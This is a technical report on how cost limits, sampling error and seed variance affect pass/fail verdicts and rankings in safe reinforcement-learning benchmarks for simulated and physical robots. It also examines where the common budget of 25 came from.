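In Liu and colleagues' full results, BC-All passes on six of the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On four of those six, its average normalized cost is above 0.583, which corresponds to a cost above 20. On PointGoal1, one of the four, it is 0.95, or a cost of about 32.6. Someone who needed a policy for a budget of 20 could easily mistake these four passes for evidence that BC-All meets that budget.

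Most of the other methods do respond to the budget, so their costs may differ between the three tests. Multiplying the average normalized cost by 34.3 then gives a weighted mean of the three costs, with weights of 4/7 at budget 20, 2/7 at 40 and 1/7 at 80. A method that used up each budget exactly would have a weighted mean of 34.3. Here too, staying under one budget can offset exceeding another. For example, costs of 24, 36 and 64 give an average normalized cost of 0.97, which passes even though the policy exceeded the budget of 20 by a fifth.

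### How much of the change comes from the limit

BC-All is a useful control because it applies behaviour cloning to the full data and does not use a budget. Any change in its raw cost between the studies must come from something else, such as random seeds, evaluation episodes, or training code and settings.

| Method | Raw cost implied by the DSRL average | Raw cost in the test at limit 10 |
|---|---|---|
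| BC-All | 12.3 | 19.7 |
| CDT | 13.7 | 21.2 |
| BCQ-Lag | 14.7 | 13.3 |
| COptiDICE | 17.1 | 12.8 |
| CPQ | 32.6 | 7.7 |

BC-All's normalized cost rose from 0.36 in the first study to 1.97 in the second, a factor of about 5.5. Dividing by a limit of 10 instead of 34.3 explains a factor of 3.4, and the remaining factor of 1.6 is run-to-run variation in a broad sense. The lower limit alone is enough to change BC-All's verdict from pass to fail, because the first study's cost of 12.3 already exceeds 10. At a limit of 15, however, BC-All would pass with the first study's cost and fail with the second's cost of 19.7.

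A factor of 1.6 is at the high end for this robot. On the other five shared Car tasks, BC-All's raw cost in the second study was between 0.92 and 1.36 times its cost in the first. The difference is far larger on SwimmerVelocity, which limits a simulated swimmer's speed. There, the same conversion gives a cost of about 162 in one study and 30 in the other, a wider gap than the one between DSRL's strictest and loosest budgets.

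CDT lost first place on CarPush1 because its cost exceeded the second study's limit of 10. Its raw cost was about 1.5 times as high as in the first study, and BC-All's rose by a similar factor. BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE had lower costs in the second study than in the first, but still exceeded the limit.

CPQ's results are harder to interpret. Its normalized costs of 0.95 and 0.77 are consistent with a method that stays within whatever budget it is given, and its raw cost fell sharply. But its reward also rose, from −0.03 to 0.08, and a stricter limit should not improve the reward of a method that works properly. Each study used three seeds, so chance is a reasonable explanation for at least part of this.

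### One changed winner in nine tasks

CarPush1 is an extreme case of how changing the limit can change the verdict. The studies share nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, so judging five methods on each task gives 45 verdicts. Under DSRL's protocol, 16 of these are passes, but at a limit of 10, only 5 are. All 11 changes are from pass to fail.

The winner on a task is the passing method with the highest reward. Only three tasks have a winner in both studies, so only these could show a reversal. CDT wins in both studies on AntVelocity and HalfCheetahVelocity, but on CarPush1 the winner changes from CDT to CPQ. Four other tasks have a winner under DSRL's protocol but none at the stricter limit of 10. On the two button-pressing tasks, none of the five methods passes in either study.

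COptiDICE passes more tasks than CPQ under DSRL's protocol (four of nine versus three) but fewer at a limit of 10 (one versus two). This reversal is weak evidence about either method because the counts are small and come from separate training runs.

Re-scoring a single study avoids the problem of separate runs. On CarGoal2, where the car drives to a series of goals among many hazards, Zheng and colleagues' results produce a different winner at each of the four limits that the two studies use:

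| Limit | Highest reward within it | Reward | Raw cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | FISOR | 0.06 | 3.3 |
| 20 | TREBI | 0.13 | 11.6 |
| 40 | BC-All | 0.22 | 33.0 |
| 80 | CDT | 0.45 | 60.5 |

TREBI plans with a diffusion model, which produces a sample by gradually removing noise. It generates possible trajectories and steers them towards low cost. Both TREBI and CDT had a cost limit of 10 here and might have received more reward with a limit of 80.

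Including FISOR changes the comparison on CarPush1. Its reward of 0.28 is the highest of the seven methods in its study, and its raw cost of 2.8 is the lowest, so it ranks first at any limit of 2.8 or higher. The limit of 10 affects how many of the other methods fail, but not which method ranks first.

### A method without a budget still needs one for its verdict

FISOR is designed to avoid every violation rather than keep the total within a budget. It first uses the recordings to estimate the states from which all further violations can still be avoided. In those states, it looks for high reward among the actions that keep this possible. In the remaining states, it aims to keep violations as small as possible. Zheng and colleagues see not needing a cost limit as an advantage, since choosing a good one takes engineering insight and the right limit may differ between tasks.

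The advantage applies to training. FISOR aims for zero violations but did not achieve zero cost on any of the six Car tasks, so it would fail all six under a limit of zero. It passes because the evaluation allows a cost of 10. Zheng and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to limited data and errors in the learned estimates.

The main claim in the FISOR paper is that FISOR is the only method tested that satisfies the safety requirement on every task. On the nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, this holds for any common limit from 8.9, FISOR's highest cost (on CarPush2), up to 37.5, where TREBI also passes all nine. The claim therefore holds at DSRL's budget of 20 but would not hold at 40 or 80.

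TREBI's own results are much more sensitive to the limit. It passes three of the nine tasks at a limit of 10 and six at a limit of 12, because its costs on CarPush1, CarGoal1 and CarGoal2 lie between 10.3 and 11.6. With 60 episodes per task, it would be rash to call those three results failures of the method.

### Retraining offline for a tighter limit

Re-scoring leaves out the retraining a designer would do if a requirement became stricter. BC-Safe, a very simple example in DSRL, imitates only the recorded rollouts that satisfy the constraint, so a lower budget removes rollouts from its training data and changes the resulting policy. Averaged over the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, BC-Safe has a normalized cost of 0.75 and a reward of 0.34, compared with 3.03 and 0.46 for BC-All. Unfortunately, Zheng and colleagues did not include BC-Safe in their main comparison, so it does not show how well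 plain imitation copes with a limit of 10 once the high-cost rollouts are removed.

More elaborate methods respond less predictably to the limit. Zheng and colleagues ran several of them at three cost limits in three environments and found most of them highly sensitive to the choice. In some cases, a smaller limit even led to a higher final cost. If that is typical, designers cannot rely on the limit to predict the finished policy's cost. They have to tune it like other settings, and the smallest limit may not produce the safest policy.

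The likely cause of this surprising result is how these methods learn about cost. Liu and colleagues explain that an offline algorithm that underestimates cost applies hardly any penalty and produces a reckless policy, while one that overestimates it produces an overly cautious policy. The algorithm cannot discover the error by driving the car. Zheng and colleagues add that Lagrangian methods learn the reward estimate, the cost estimate, the policy and the multiplier together, so a small error in one can grow as it affects the others. A tighter limit may make this worse by pushing the policy towards behaviour that few recorded rollouts contain, where its estimates rest on the least data. This effect of a tighter limit is an inference, and the three-limit test does not isolate it.

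The result also may not generalize. Zheng and colleagues tested only three environments, and they used the test to argue for a method that needs no limit. The result fits the CarPush1 comparison, in which CDT's cost was no lower under a limit of only 10. But both observations come from the same laboratory's runs, so they are not independent.

### Retraining when the policy can practise

Results were more orderly on the first-person Doom tasks from the previous section. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) retrained PPOLag on the easiest level of all six tasks, once with a higher budget than the default and once with a lower one. PPOLag kept to each new budget and earned lower rewards when the budget was tighter.

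PPOLag trains in the environment, so it can measure how far its policy exceeds the cost limit and correct it. An offline method has to estimate its policy's cost from recordings of other policies. This difference probably explains much of the contrast with Zheng and colleagues' results, although the tasks and algorithms differ too.

The amount of reward that PPOLag lost varied, and Tomilin and colleagues report that on some tasks the reward changed out of proportion to the change in budget. If halving the budget cuts one method's reward by a tenth and another's by half, their ranking can change even when both meet the new limit. The HASARD test cannot show whether this happens, because the researchers retrained only one method. Finding out would require retraining at least two methods at every budget and comparing their rewards each time.

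A third test of retraining concerns a method that never sees the true cost. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, study policies that learn what is safe from labels. For each pair of rollouts, a label states which one is preferable, and a further label marks each rollout as safe or unsafe according to the true limit. A common way to turn such comparisons into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives rollout 1 a probability of

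$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\hat C(\tau_1)-\hat C(\tau_2)}}$$

of being the preferred one, where $\hat C$ is the learned cost. The lower its learned cost relative to the other rollout's, the more likely it is to be preferred.

Comparisons show which rollouts are worse much more reliably than how much worse they are. Li and colleagues argue that the learned costs therefore tend to be distributed symmetrically, whereas true costs have a long tail of very bad rollouts. The learned average comes out too low, so a policy that appears within the limit can actually exceed it. In their tests on Goal, a navigation task with a limit of 20, PPO-BT, a baseline that learns costs from comparisons, ended with a true cost of 26.97. Their own method, PbCRL, pushes the learned cost of unsafe rollouts beyond an extra margin to restore the tail. It ended at 18.50, with slightly less reward (23.41 against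 24.26).

Li and colleagues tried to improve PPO-BT by training it with cost targets of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. Lower targets reduced its true cost, which did not happen with some of the offline methods, but its trade-off between reward and cost on this task remained worse than PbCRL's. They also point out that when people express the limit only through labels, the designer has no number to lower, and changing what counts as safe would require new labels.

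### One limit for every task, or a limit for each

Li and colleagues do not use a single budget across their navigation tasks. They scale it with difficulty, to 20 on Goal, 35 on Push and 40 on Button. Besides PPO-BT and PbCRL, they test RLSF, another method that learns from labels, and PPO-Lag, which sees the true cost and serves as the benchmark for the rest. The average return and cost over five seeds were as follows:

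| Task and its limit | PPO-Lag | PbCRL | RLSF | PPO-BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.50 / 20.70 | 23.41 / 18.50 | 5.78 / 8.20 | 24.26 / 26.97 |
| Push, 35 | 4.77 / 36.17 | 3.20 / 34.86 | 1.07 / 20.05 | 4.09 / 41.85 |
| Button, 40 | 8.96 / 38.25 | 8.73 / 37.51 | −2.01 / 4.26 | 9.01 / 50.78 |

PbCRL and RLSF both stay within these limits on all three tasks. PbCRL earns a reasonable return, but RLSF does very little of each task. PPO-BT exceeds the limits on all three.

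The results look quite different when the same policies are re-scored at a common limit of 20. PbCRL still passes on Goal. No method passes on Push, though RLSF misses by only 0.05. Only RLSF passes on Button, and its return is negative. A reader might conclude from these results that safe learning had failed on two of the three tasks, or that RLSF was the best method for Button.

With a common limit of 40, other methods rank first. All four methods now meet the limit on Goal, and PPO-BT ranks first there because it has the highest return. On Push and Button, PPO-Lag ranks first among the methods that meet the limit. PPO-BT's policy for Goal is the same one that failed at 20. Its cost is nearly 50% higher than PbCRL's, while its return is less than one point higher.

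As with HASARD's halved budgets, failing Push and Button at a limit of 20 doesn't show what the methods could do if trained for that limit. But the table does show that scaling the limits substantially affects the results. "PbCRL passes every task" means that it met a different limit on each of the three tasks, and the limit on Button allows twice the cost of the limit on Goal.

Tasks with similar names can also differ in ways that no choice of limit removes. Liu and colleagues found that many methods failed the Circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium but stayed safe on almost identically defined Circle tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym, a second collection of simulated robots. They attribute this to the longer episodes and shorter time steps in Safety-Gymnasium. The budgets also differ, with 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in Bullet-Safety-Gym. Dividing cost by the budget puts the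 results on one scale but does not make the tasks equally hard.

### Policies that take the budget as an input

Training a new policy for every budget takes a lot of computation, so some methods train one policy that takes the budget as an input. The main example in these studies is CDT, which builds on the Decision Transformer. The Decision Transformer predicts the next action from recent observations and actions, together with the total reward it should still collect. CDT adds another input, the cost it may still incur.

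During training, both numbers come from the recordings. If a recorded rollout collected a reward of 15 and a cost of 8 from some point on, the network learns to associate those values with the action taken there. At test time, the operator enters a target reward and a cost budget. After each step, the program subtracts the reward and cost from that step and gives the network what remains. A car that has used 18 of its budget of 20 therefore receives the same kind of signal as a recorded car with only 2 units of cost ahead of it.

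One trained network can serve any budget in this way. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that only sequence-predicting methods like this one could adapt to new limits without substantial retraining or retuning. However, the design does not guarantee that the measured cost will match the request. The network has learned what usually accompanies a given number in the data, and the operator may ask for a combination of high reward and low cost that the recordings hardly contain.

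In DSRL, a normalized cost of 1 means that a policy matched its budget exactly. CDT's normalized cost varies widely between tasks, from 0.01 on HalfCheetahVelocity to 2.53 on CarCircle2, and 12 of its 21 Safety-Gymnasium results are above 1. Its averages are still close to 1, at 1.06 over the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 1.04 over the eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym, largely because overshoots and undershoots cancel out. A low value is not necessarily a fault. On HalfCheetahVelocity, CDT gets the full reward of 1.0 at almost no cost, so using more of its budget was unnecessary.

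CDT kept to the limit of 10 much less well. Its average normalized cost on the nine shared tasks is 4.31 in Zheng and colleagues' test, against 0.97 in DSRL. Some increase is expected because the cost is divided by a smaller limit, but raw cost should have fallen if CDT had kept to that limit. On the six Car tasks, its average raw cost instead rose from about 42 in DSRL to 60 in the later test. BC-All's rose from 30 to 36 on the same six tasks, which gives an idea of how much the studies differ for reasons unrelated to the budget. CarButton2 accounts for most of CDT's rise beyond BC-All's. Without that task, both methods had raw costs about a fifth higher in the later study, and there is still no sign that setting the limit to 10 reduced CDT's raw cost.

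In Zheng and colleagues' results, TREBI, which was also designed for budgets chosen at run time, comes closer to the requested budget than CDT does on Safety-Gymnasium. Its average normalized cost there is 1.36, and four of its nine costs lie between 9.7 and 11.6, against a limit of 10. On the driving simulator MetaDrive, CDT is closer, with a normalized cost of 1.45 to TREBI's 3.18 at a limit of 5. How closely a policy follows its budget thus depends a good deal on the task, and neither method is reliably better.

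These results do not show whether CDT and TREBI would swap ranks as the requested budget changes, because DSRL averages results over three budgets and the later study's main comparison uses a single limit for each task. Neither policy needs retraining for a new budget, so an experimenter could find out by running both at several budgets and reporting reward and raw cost separately for each budget.

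## How many rollouts does a verdict near the limit need?

The reversals so far came from changing the budget, with each measured cost treated as exact. But a fresh set of rollouts from the same policy would give a different average cost. Close to the limit, this sampling error can decide whether a policy passes. It can also make the worse of two policies rank higher, even when the budget stays the same.

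Suppose the budget is 25 and an evaluator runs two policies for 60 independent rollouts each. Policy A has a true average cost of 24 and policy B has one of 28, so A is safe and B is not. Both have a standard deviation of 40 in episode cost. (A policy that costs about 91 in 26% of its rollouts and nothing in the others has a mean of 24 and roughly this spread.) The average of 60 rollouts then has a standard error, or typical distance from the true mean, of $40/\sqrt{60}\approx 5.2$. For a policy with true mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of passing after $n$ rollouts is about

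$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d-\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. This gives 58% for A and 28% for B. The possible pairs of verdicts have these probabilities:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 16% | 41% |
| A fails | 12% | 30% |

The evaluator gets both verdicts right in 41% of comparisons, and in 12% the unsafe policy, B, passes while the safe one, A, fails. Quadrupling the number of rollouts only halves the standard error, so the evaluator needs about 4,300 rollouts for A to pass 95% of the time. B is three times as far from the limit, so about 480 rollouts are enough for it to fail 95% of the time.

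### Why rollouts do not replace training seeds

The 60 rollouts in this example come from one finished policy. In the two offline studies, the 60 rollouts per task came from three training runs. Training uses random numbers determined by a starting value called the seed, and the same algorithm may produce a safe policy from one seed and an unsafe one from another. Running one policy more times gives a better estimate of its cost, but doesn't show what another seed would produce.

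*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives a variance formula for results with several levels. With $m$ seeds and $N$ rollouts per seed, and a new random layout for every rollout, it reduces to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar C)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{roll}}^2}{mN}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of true average cost between seeds, and $\sigma_{\text{roll}}$ is the standard deviation between rollouts of one policy. Only the second term shrinks when $N$ grows. If the two standard deviations are 10 and 40, the standard errors are:

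| Design | Total rollouts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seeds, 20 rollouts each | 60 | 7.7 |
| 3 seeds, 200 rollouts each | 600 | 6.0 |
| 12 seeds, 5 rollouts each | 60 | 5.9 |

Twelve seeds with 5 rollouts each are slightly better than three seeds with 200 each, although they need nine more training runs. If the evaluator treated the 60 rollouts from three seeds as independent, the formula would give 5.3 instead of 7.7. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) splits the variance in a similar way and finds that, with ten seeds and ten episodes per seed, adding episodes hardly reduces it. Layouts can cause the same problem as seeds, so *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) estimates separate variances for seeds, maps, combinations of the two, and leftover noise. Running more rollouts on the same few maps cannot average out their difficulty.

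A factory about to install one particular policy only needs rollouts of that policy, but a researcher who claims that a training method keeps to a budget needs to test policies trained from many seeds. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) states that its intervals describe individual trained policies and don't account for the randomness of training.

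### An interval that respects both

The simplest method is to average the rollouts within each seed and then treat the $m$ seed averages as the data. If $s$ is their standard deviation, the 95% interval is

$$\bar C\pm t_{m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $t_{m-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is 4.30 for three seeds, 2.78 for five and 2.09 for twenty. The seed averages already contain the noise from their rollouts, so it needs no separate term. Suppose five seeds have average costs of 14, 17, 20, 22 and 27. Their mean is 20 and the interval runs from 13.9 to 26.1, which includes a limit of 25. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) uses a multiplier of 1.96 instead, which is accurate for large samples. Here it would give 15.7 to 24.3, and the method would appear to be safely within the limit.

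A hierarchical bootstrap does the same by resampling. The evaluator draws seeds at random with replacement, draws rollouts with replacement within each chosen seed, computes the average, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of those averages. Resampling the seeds can change a conclusion, as it did in *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study outside robotics. For one small positive effect, averaging over seeds first gave an interval of 0.0004 to 0.0075. Resampling the seeds too gave −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, so the paper reported no effect.

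Neither calculation can make up for having very few seeds. With three seeds, the bootstrap can draw only ten distinct samples. *Position* (2024) found that bootstrapped 95% intervals in reinforcement learning did not reach 95% coverage until about 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. Tomilin and colleagues trained the CRAX baselines with 20 seeds. The half-width of the interval on the final score fell from about 90% of the mean at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five. On two tasks, however, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20 because the first runs happened to have similar scores.

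Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explained how to choose the number of seeds from the error rates a researcher will accept. According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), five runs are too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and even 30 can be too few when the results are heavily skewed. Cost is often skewed because a few runs or rollouts can account for most of it.

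### Two methods on either side of 25

In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) propose a training method in which each violation reduces the credit a policy gets for its current and future rewards, instead of adding to a running cost total. They test two algorithms based on this idea, VT-MPO and AS-SAC, on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25. They mark each method as feasible or violating, then compare rewards among the feasible ones.

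On PointGoal, after three million training steps, VT-MPO had a cost of 30.3 ± 17.9 and AS-SAC had a cost of 23.3 ± 11.4. VT-MPO therefore counts as violating the limit and AS-SAC as feasible. If the intervals are symmetric, they run from 12.4 to 48.2 and from 11.9 to 34.7, so both contain the limit. The rewards are also close, at 17.7 and 18.1. The results do support the conclusion that longer training helped, because after one million steps both methods had costs near 60, with intervals of about ±8.

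However, VT-MPO's interval may not be symmetric. The table captions define ± as the larger side of the confidence interval and give no confidence level. Some intervals must be asymmetric, because cost cannot be negative and a method called WCSAC has a PointGoal cost of 0.0 ± 28.1 after one million steps. If VT-MPO's interval extends 17.9 upwards but less than 5.3 downwards, it excludes 25, and "violating" is justified at whatever confidence level the interval has. Publishing both ends of each interval would show whether this is the case.

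Milosevic and colleagues summarise five seeds by the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarter of the results before averaging. With five runs, common software drops one at each end. Runs with costs of 20, 22, 23, 25 and 200 would then have an interquartile mean of 23.3, although their ordinary mean is 58. The interquartile mean is a sensible summary of a typical run, but a CMDP constrains the expected cost, and the run at 200 counts towards that.

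Tasks other than PointGoal also have verdicts near the limit. After one million steps, 18 of the 64 cost intervals (eight methods on eight tasks) contain the limit of 25, if each ± is read as a symmetric interval. On RacecarCircle, the winner depends on whether AS-SAC counts as safe. It has a reward of 26.6 and a cost of 22.6 ± 11.6, while no other method under the limit has a reward above 1.6.

### A confidence band for the whole cost curve

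Sampling error also affects the cost distribution curve, which gives the pass rate at every budget. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far a measured curve $\hat F$ is likely to be from the true curve $F$. As *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) explains, the true curve lies within $\varepsilon$ of the measured one at every point at once, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, if

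$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

At 95% confidence ($\alpha = 0.05$), the half-width $\varepsilon$ is about 0.30 for 20 rollouts, 0.14 for 100 and 0.04 for 1,000. The result holds for any shape of distribution but requires independent rollouts from a single policy, so an evaluator cannot simply pool rollouts from several seeds.

Suppose 90 of 100 rollouts cost at most 25. The band puts the true pass rate at that budget between 76% and 100%. An ordinary interval for that budget is narrower, from about 83% to 94%, but it holds only if the evaluator chose the budget beforehand. *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) justifies the band by noting that intervals for single points do not guarantee that the entire curve lies inside them. With a band, a reader can look up any budget after seeing the results.

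Comparing two policies takes more rollouts than these widths suggest. Each band needs 97.5% confidence for both curves to lie within their bands with 95% confidence, which gives a half-width of 0.15 at 100 rollouts. The bands separate only where the measured pass rates are at least about 30 percentage points apart. If two curves cross but stay closer than that, the bands do not establish that the policies' ranking reverses.

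*Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) constructs narrower bands that are exact for continuous distributions. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) uses one-sided bounds and computes the smallest number of robot rollouts that reaches a chosen precision. A one-sided bound suits a safety test because the evaluator mainly needs to avoid overstating the pass rate. At 100 rollouts, the one-sided DKW inequality gives a margin of 0.12, compared with 0.14 for the two-sided form.

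### No violations in n rollouts

A policy with no violations in its test may still violate the constraint in use. If each rollout has a probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent rollouts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, or 2.996, rounded. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug researchers use it when a trial records no cases of a side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. For 99% confidence, the number is 4.6 instead of 3.

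After 60 rollouts without a violation, the true violation rate could still be 5%. In a task with 1,000 steps and a cost of up to 1 per step, a violation could add up to a cost of 1,000, and a 5% rate of such violations would mean an average cost of 50. Without some assumption about how bad a violation can be, it takes 120 clean rollouts, not 60, to guarantee a budget of 25. This is a worst case, since most violations are much shorter, but a robot that gets stuck against an obstacle early in the episode could come close to it.

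By the same calculation, an evaluator testing a chance constraint needs 59 rollouts in a row within the budget to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of rollouts exceed it. For a 1% limit, the number is 299. If 4 of 100 rollouts exceed the budget, the measured rate is below 5%, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 9%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before interpreting a zero. For a robot, that means checking which events the cost function counts. If it counts only contact with marked obstacles, a robot can knock over everything else in the room and still record zero cost.

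### Passes, fails or undecided

An evaluator can allow for sampling error by adding a third verdict. The policy passes if the whole confidence interval for its cost is at or below the budget, fails if the whole interval is above it, and is undecided otherwise.

In the example with 60 rollouts and a standard deviation of 40, the 95% interval extends about 10.1 on either side of the measured average. A policy would have to average below 14.9 to pass or above 35.1 to fail. Policy A, whose true mean is 24, would be undecided about 95% of the time, and policy B about 91%. The chance that B passes while A fails drops from 12% to less than 0.01%.

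The rule avoids almost all the reversals, but it rarely yields a verdict for policies this close to the limit. The table shows how many rollouts are needed for an 80% chance of a correct verdict with a 95% interval, again with a standard deviation of 40.

| Distance of true cost from the limit | Rollouts | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,600 | 210 hours |
| 3 | 1,400 | 23 hours |
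| 10 | 130 | 2 hours |
| 20 | 30 | half an hour |

Even the number of rollouts in the top row may be practical in simulation, but it usually isn't on physical robots. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, say typical hardware evaluations use 10 to 60 trials, which is only enough for policies well away from the limit. Automation helps somewhat. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), the AutoEval system ran about 850 episodes on a robot arm in 24 hours with three human interventions. At that rate, the rollouts in the top row would take 15 days.

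An undecided verdict should have different consequences in different settings. Before deployment, it makes sense to treat the policy as not yet passed, since whoever wants to run the robot has to show that it is safe. In a ranking, undecided comparisons can become ties. For example, the Toyota team gives policies the same letter if its tests cannot separate them.

### Stopping early without cheating

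An evaluator who checks an ordinary 95% interval after every rollout and stops as soon as it excludes the limit will be wrong more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance to be misled. Sequential tests correct for this. The one by Snyder and colleagues, N-SCORE, works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1, and after each pair of rollouts it multiplies the stake by

$$1+\xi\,(r_1-r_0),$$

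where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the new and old policies' scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The size of the bet, $\xi$, is also between 0 and 1, and the evaluator fixes it before seeing the pair. If the new policy is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore stop at 20 and declare the new policy better. If the trials run out first, the comparison stays undecided.

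Snyder and colleagues applied this to the Toyota team's results on five physical tasks, with up to 50 rollouts per policy on each. When they scored rollouts only as success or failure, the best test for such data reached a decision on two tasks. N-SCORE reached a decision on four when they gave partial credit for completed subtasks, with 286 rollouts in total instead of 500. Episode cost is already a graded score, so an evaluator who records only whether each rollout went over budget loses information that could shorten the test.

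The method compares two policies, but one can adapt it to a budget by replacing one policy's score with the limit and betting that the cost is lower. In a 1,000-step task, a budget of 25 becomes 0.025 on the scale from 0 to 1. Even if a policy has no violations, the stake grows by a factor of at most 1.025 per rollout and takes 122 rollouts to reach 20. That is close to the 120 from the rule of three, so early stopping doesn't remove the need to rule out rare, very long violations.

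### Current guidance for robot tests

Most advice on robot statistics concerns success rates, but it also applies to the pass rate at $d$, since both are shares of rollouts. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that 10 trials leave an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points when the rate is near 50%. For claims about single tasks, it recommends at least 100 episodes per task, which reduces the uncertainty to about ±10 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* also proposes 100 real rollouts for estimating a single rate. To detect a 20-point difference between two policies, it proposes 57 matched pairs, in which both policies start from the same conditions. These numbers are calculated using an assumed rate of disagreement between the two policies, and nobody has yet run the protocol.

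*Physical AI* (2026) recommends Wilson or Clopper–Pearson intervals for rates near 0 or 1, where the usual normal approximation is unreliable. This matters especially for safety, since an acceptable policy should have a pass rate close to 1. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends that researchers report test conditions, use several measures besides success rate, analyse results statistically and describe how the robot failed.

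All these sample sizes assume independent trials, but trials on physical robots aren't always independent. They may share an operator or a setup, and the robot's parts may wear or heat up during a long session. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks, doesn't reset the scene between jobs, so a misplaced part can affect later jobs. It therefore recommends using the run, not the job, as the statistical unit, or accounting for the dependence within each run. An evaluator with 5 runs of 20 jobs each may have closer to 5 independent observations than 100.

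## Where did the limits in use come from, and how were they justified?

Whether 25 is a sensible cost limit depends on why someone chose it. More rollouts can only determine whether a policy's cost is above or below that limit. Benchmark papers usually explain their cost functions and training settings at length but state the budget in half a sentence, often with little or no justification.

### The history of 25

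Ray and colleagues base their case for constraints on engineering practice. They write that making a system safe means reducing or avoiding harm, and they cite NASA's safety requirements as an example of this view. But for their own experiments, they set the budget at $d = 25$ in a paragraph on hyperparameters and give no reason. The target cost rate of 0.025 follows from this budget, so it doesn't independently justify it.

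Ray and colleagues may have chosen a budget of 25 because ordinary training would exceed it and constrained training could meet it. In later tests reported in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), unconstrained PPO had a cost of 48.2 on PointGoal1, so the robot would have to roughly halve its time in hazards to meet that budget. But this motive is only a guess, and it fits other tasks badly.

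Safety-Gymnasium took over several Safety Gym tasks and added new robots. Ji and colleagues tested 16 algorithms on it with a cost limit of 25. In an appendix, they promise the settings "and their rationales", but they explain only some of them. For example, they write that a high initial Lagrangian multiplier makes early exploration safer but may keep the robot from completing its task. They list the cost limit among the same settings without explaining it.

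Many of the same researchers at Peking University also wrote a software library for safe reinforcement learning. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) describe its design in *OmniSafe* but give no cost limit in the main text. They report testing its algorithms on Safety Gym and on a set of speed-limited robots to confirm that the results agreed with the original papers. Reproducing those results requires the original settings, which probably helped keep the cost limit of 25 in use.

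In CRAX (2026), Tomilin and colleagues also use 25, calling a policy safe if its average cost stays below that number. They give no reason for choosing it, but they explain why one budget cannot suit every use. They argue that a car among unpredictable pedestrians may be unable to avoid every unsafe moment, whereas the control of a nuclear reactor tolerates no error. They therefore made the budget adjustable and kept 25 as the default. The other two 2026 studies cited earlier in this report for using 25, by Tetteh and Fleming and by Milosevic and colleagues, also worked with tasks from the Safety Gym family.

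### One budget for eight different tasks

CRAX applies its budget to tasks of very different lengths. The simulated robots also act at different rates, so a step is a different amount of time for each of them:

| Task | Steps | Simulated time | Allowed cost per step | Allowed cost per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher Reach | 200 | 4 s | 0.125 | 6.3 |
| Point Goal | 1,000 | 8 s | 0.025 | 3.1 |
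| Spider Lift | 500 | 25 s | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 2,000 | 30 s | 0.0125 | 0.8 |

The arm in Reacher Reach is therefore allowed about seven times as much cost per second as the humanoid. The tasks also measure cost in different units. In Spider Lift, a six-legged robot incurs cost when feet that should stay in the air touch the floor. In Humanoid Velocity, cost is the number of steps spent above a speed limit, and in Point Goal it depends on how deep the robot has moved into a hazard.

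As a result, the budget is hard to meet on some tasks and irrelevant on others. Unconstrained PPO has a cost of 1,153 on the easiest level of Humanoid Velocity. On the easiest levels of Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height, its costs are 15.0 and 20.2, so it meets the budget without being trained to limit cost. Tomilin and colleagues note that the limit is not binding on those two tasks.

The benchmark's main summary gives the number of tasks each algorithm wins and the share of tasks on which it is safe. An algorithm wins a task if it has the highest reward of those with a cost below 25. Both scores depend heavily on small differences in cost near the limit. On the easiest level of Point Goal, PPOLag wins with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS, which limits how far each update can change the policy, has a higher reward of 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 is over the limit.

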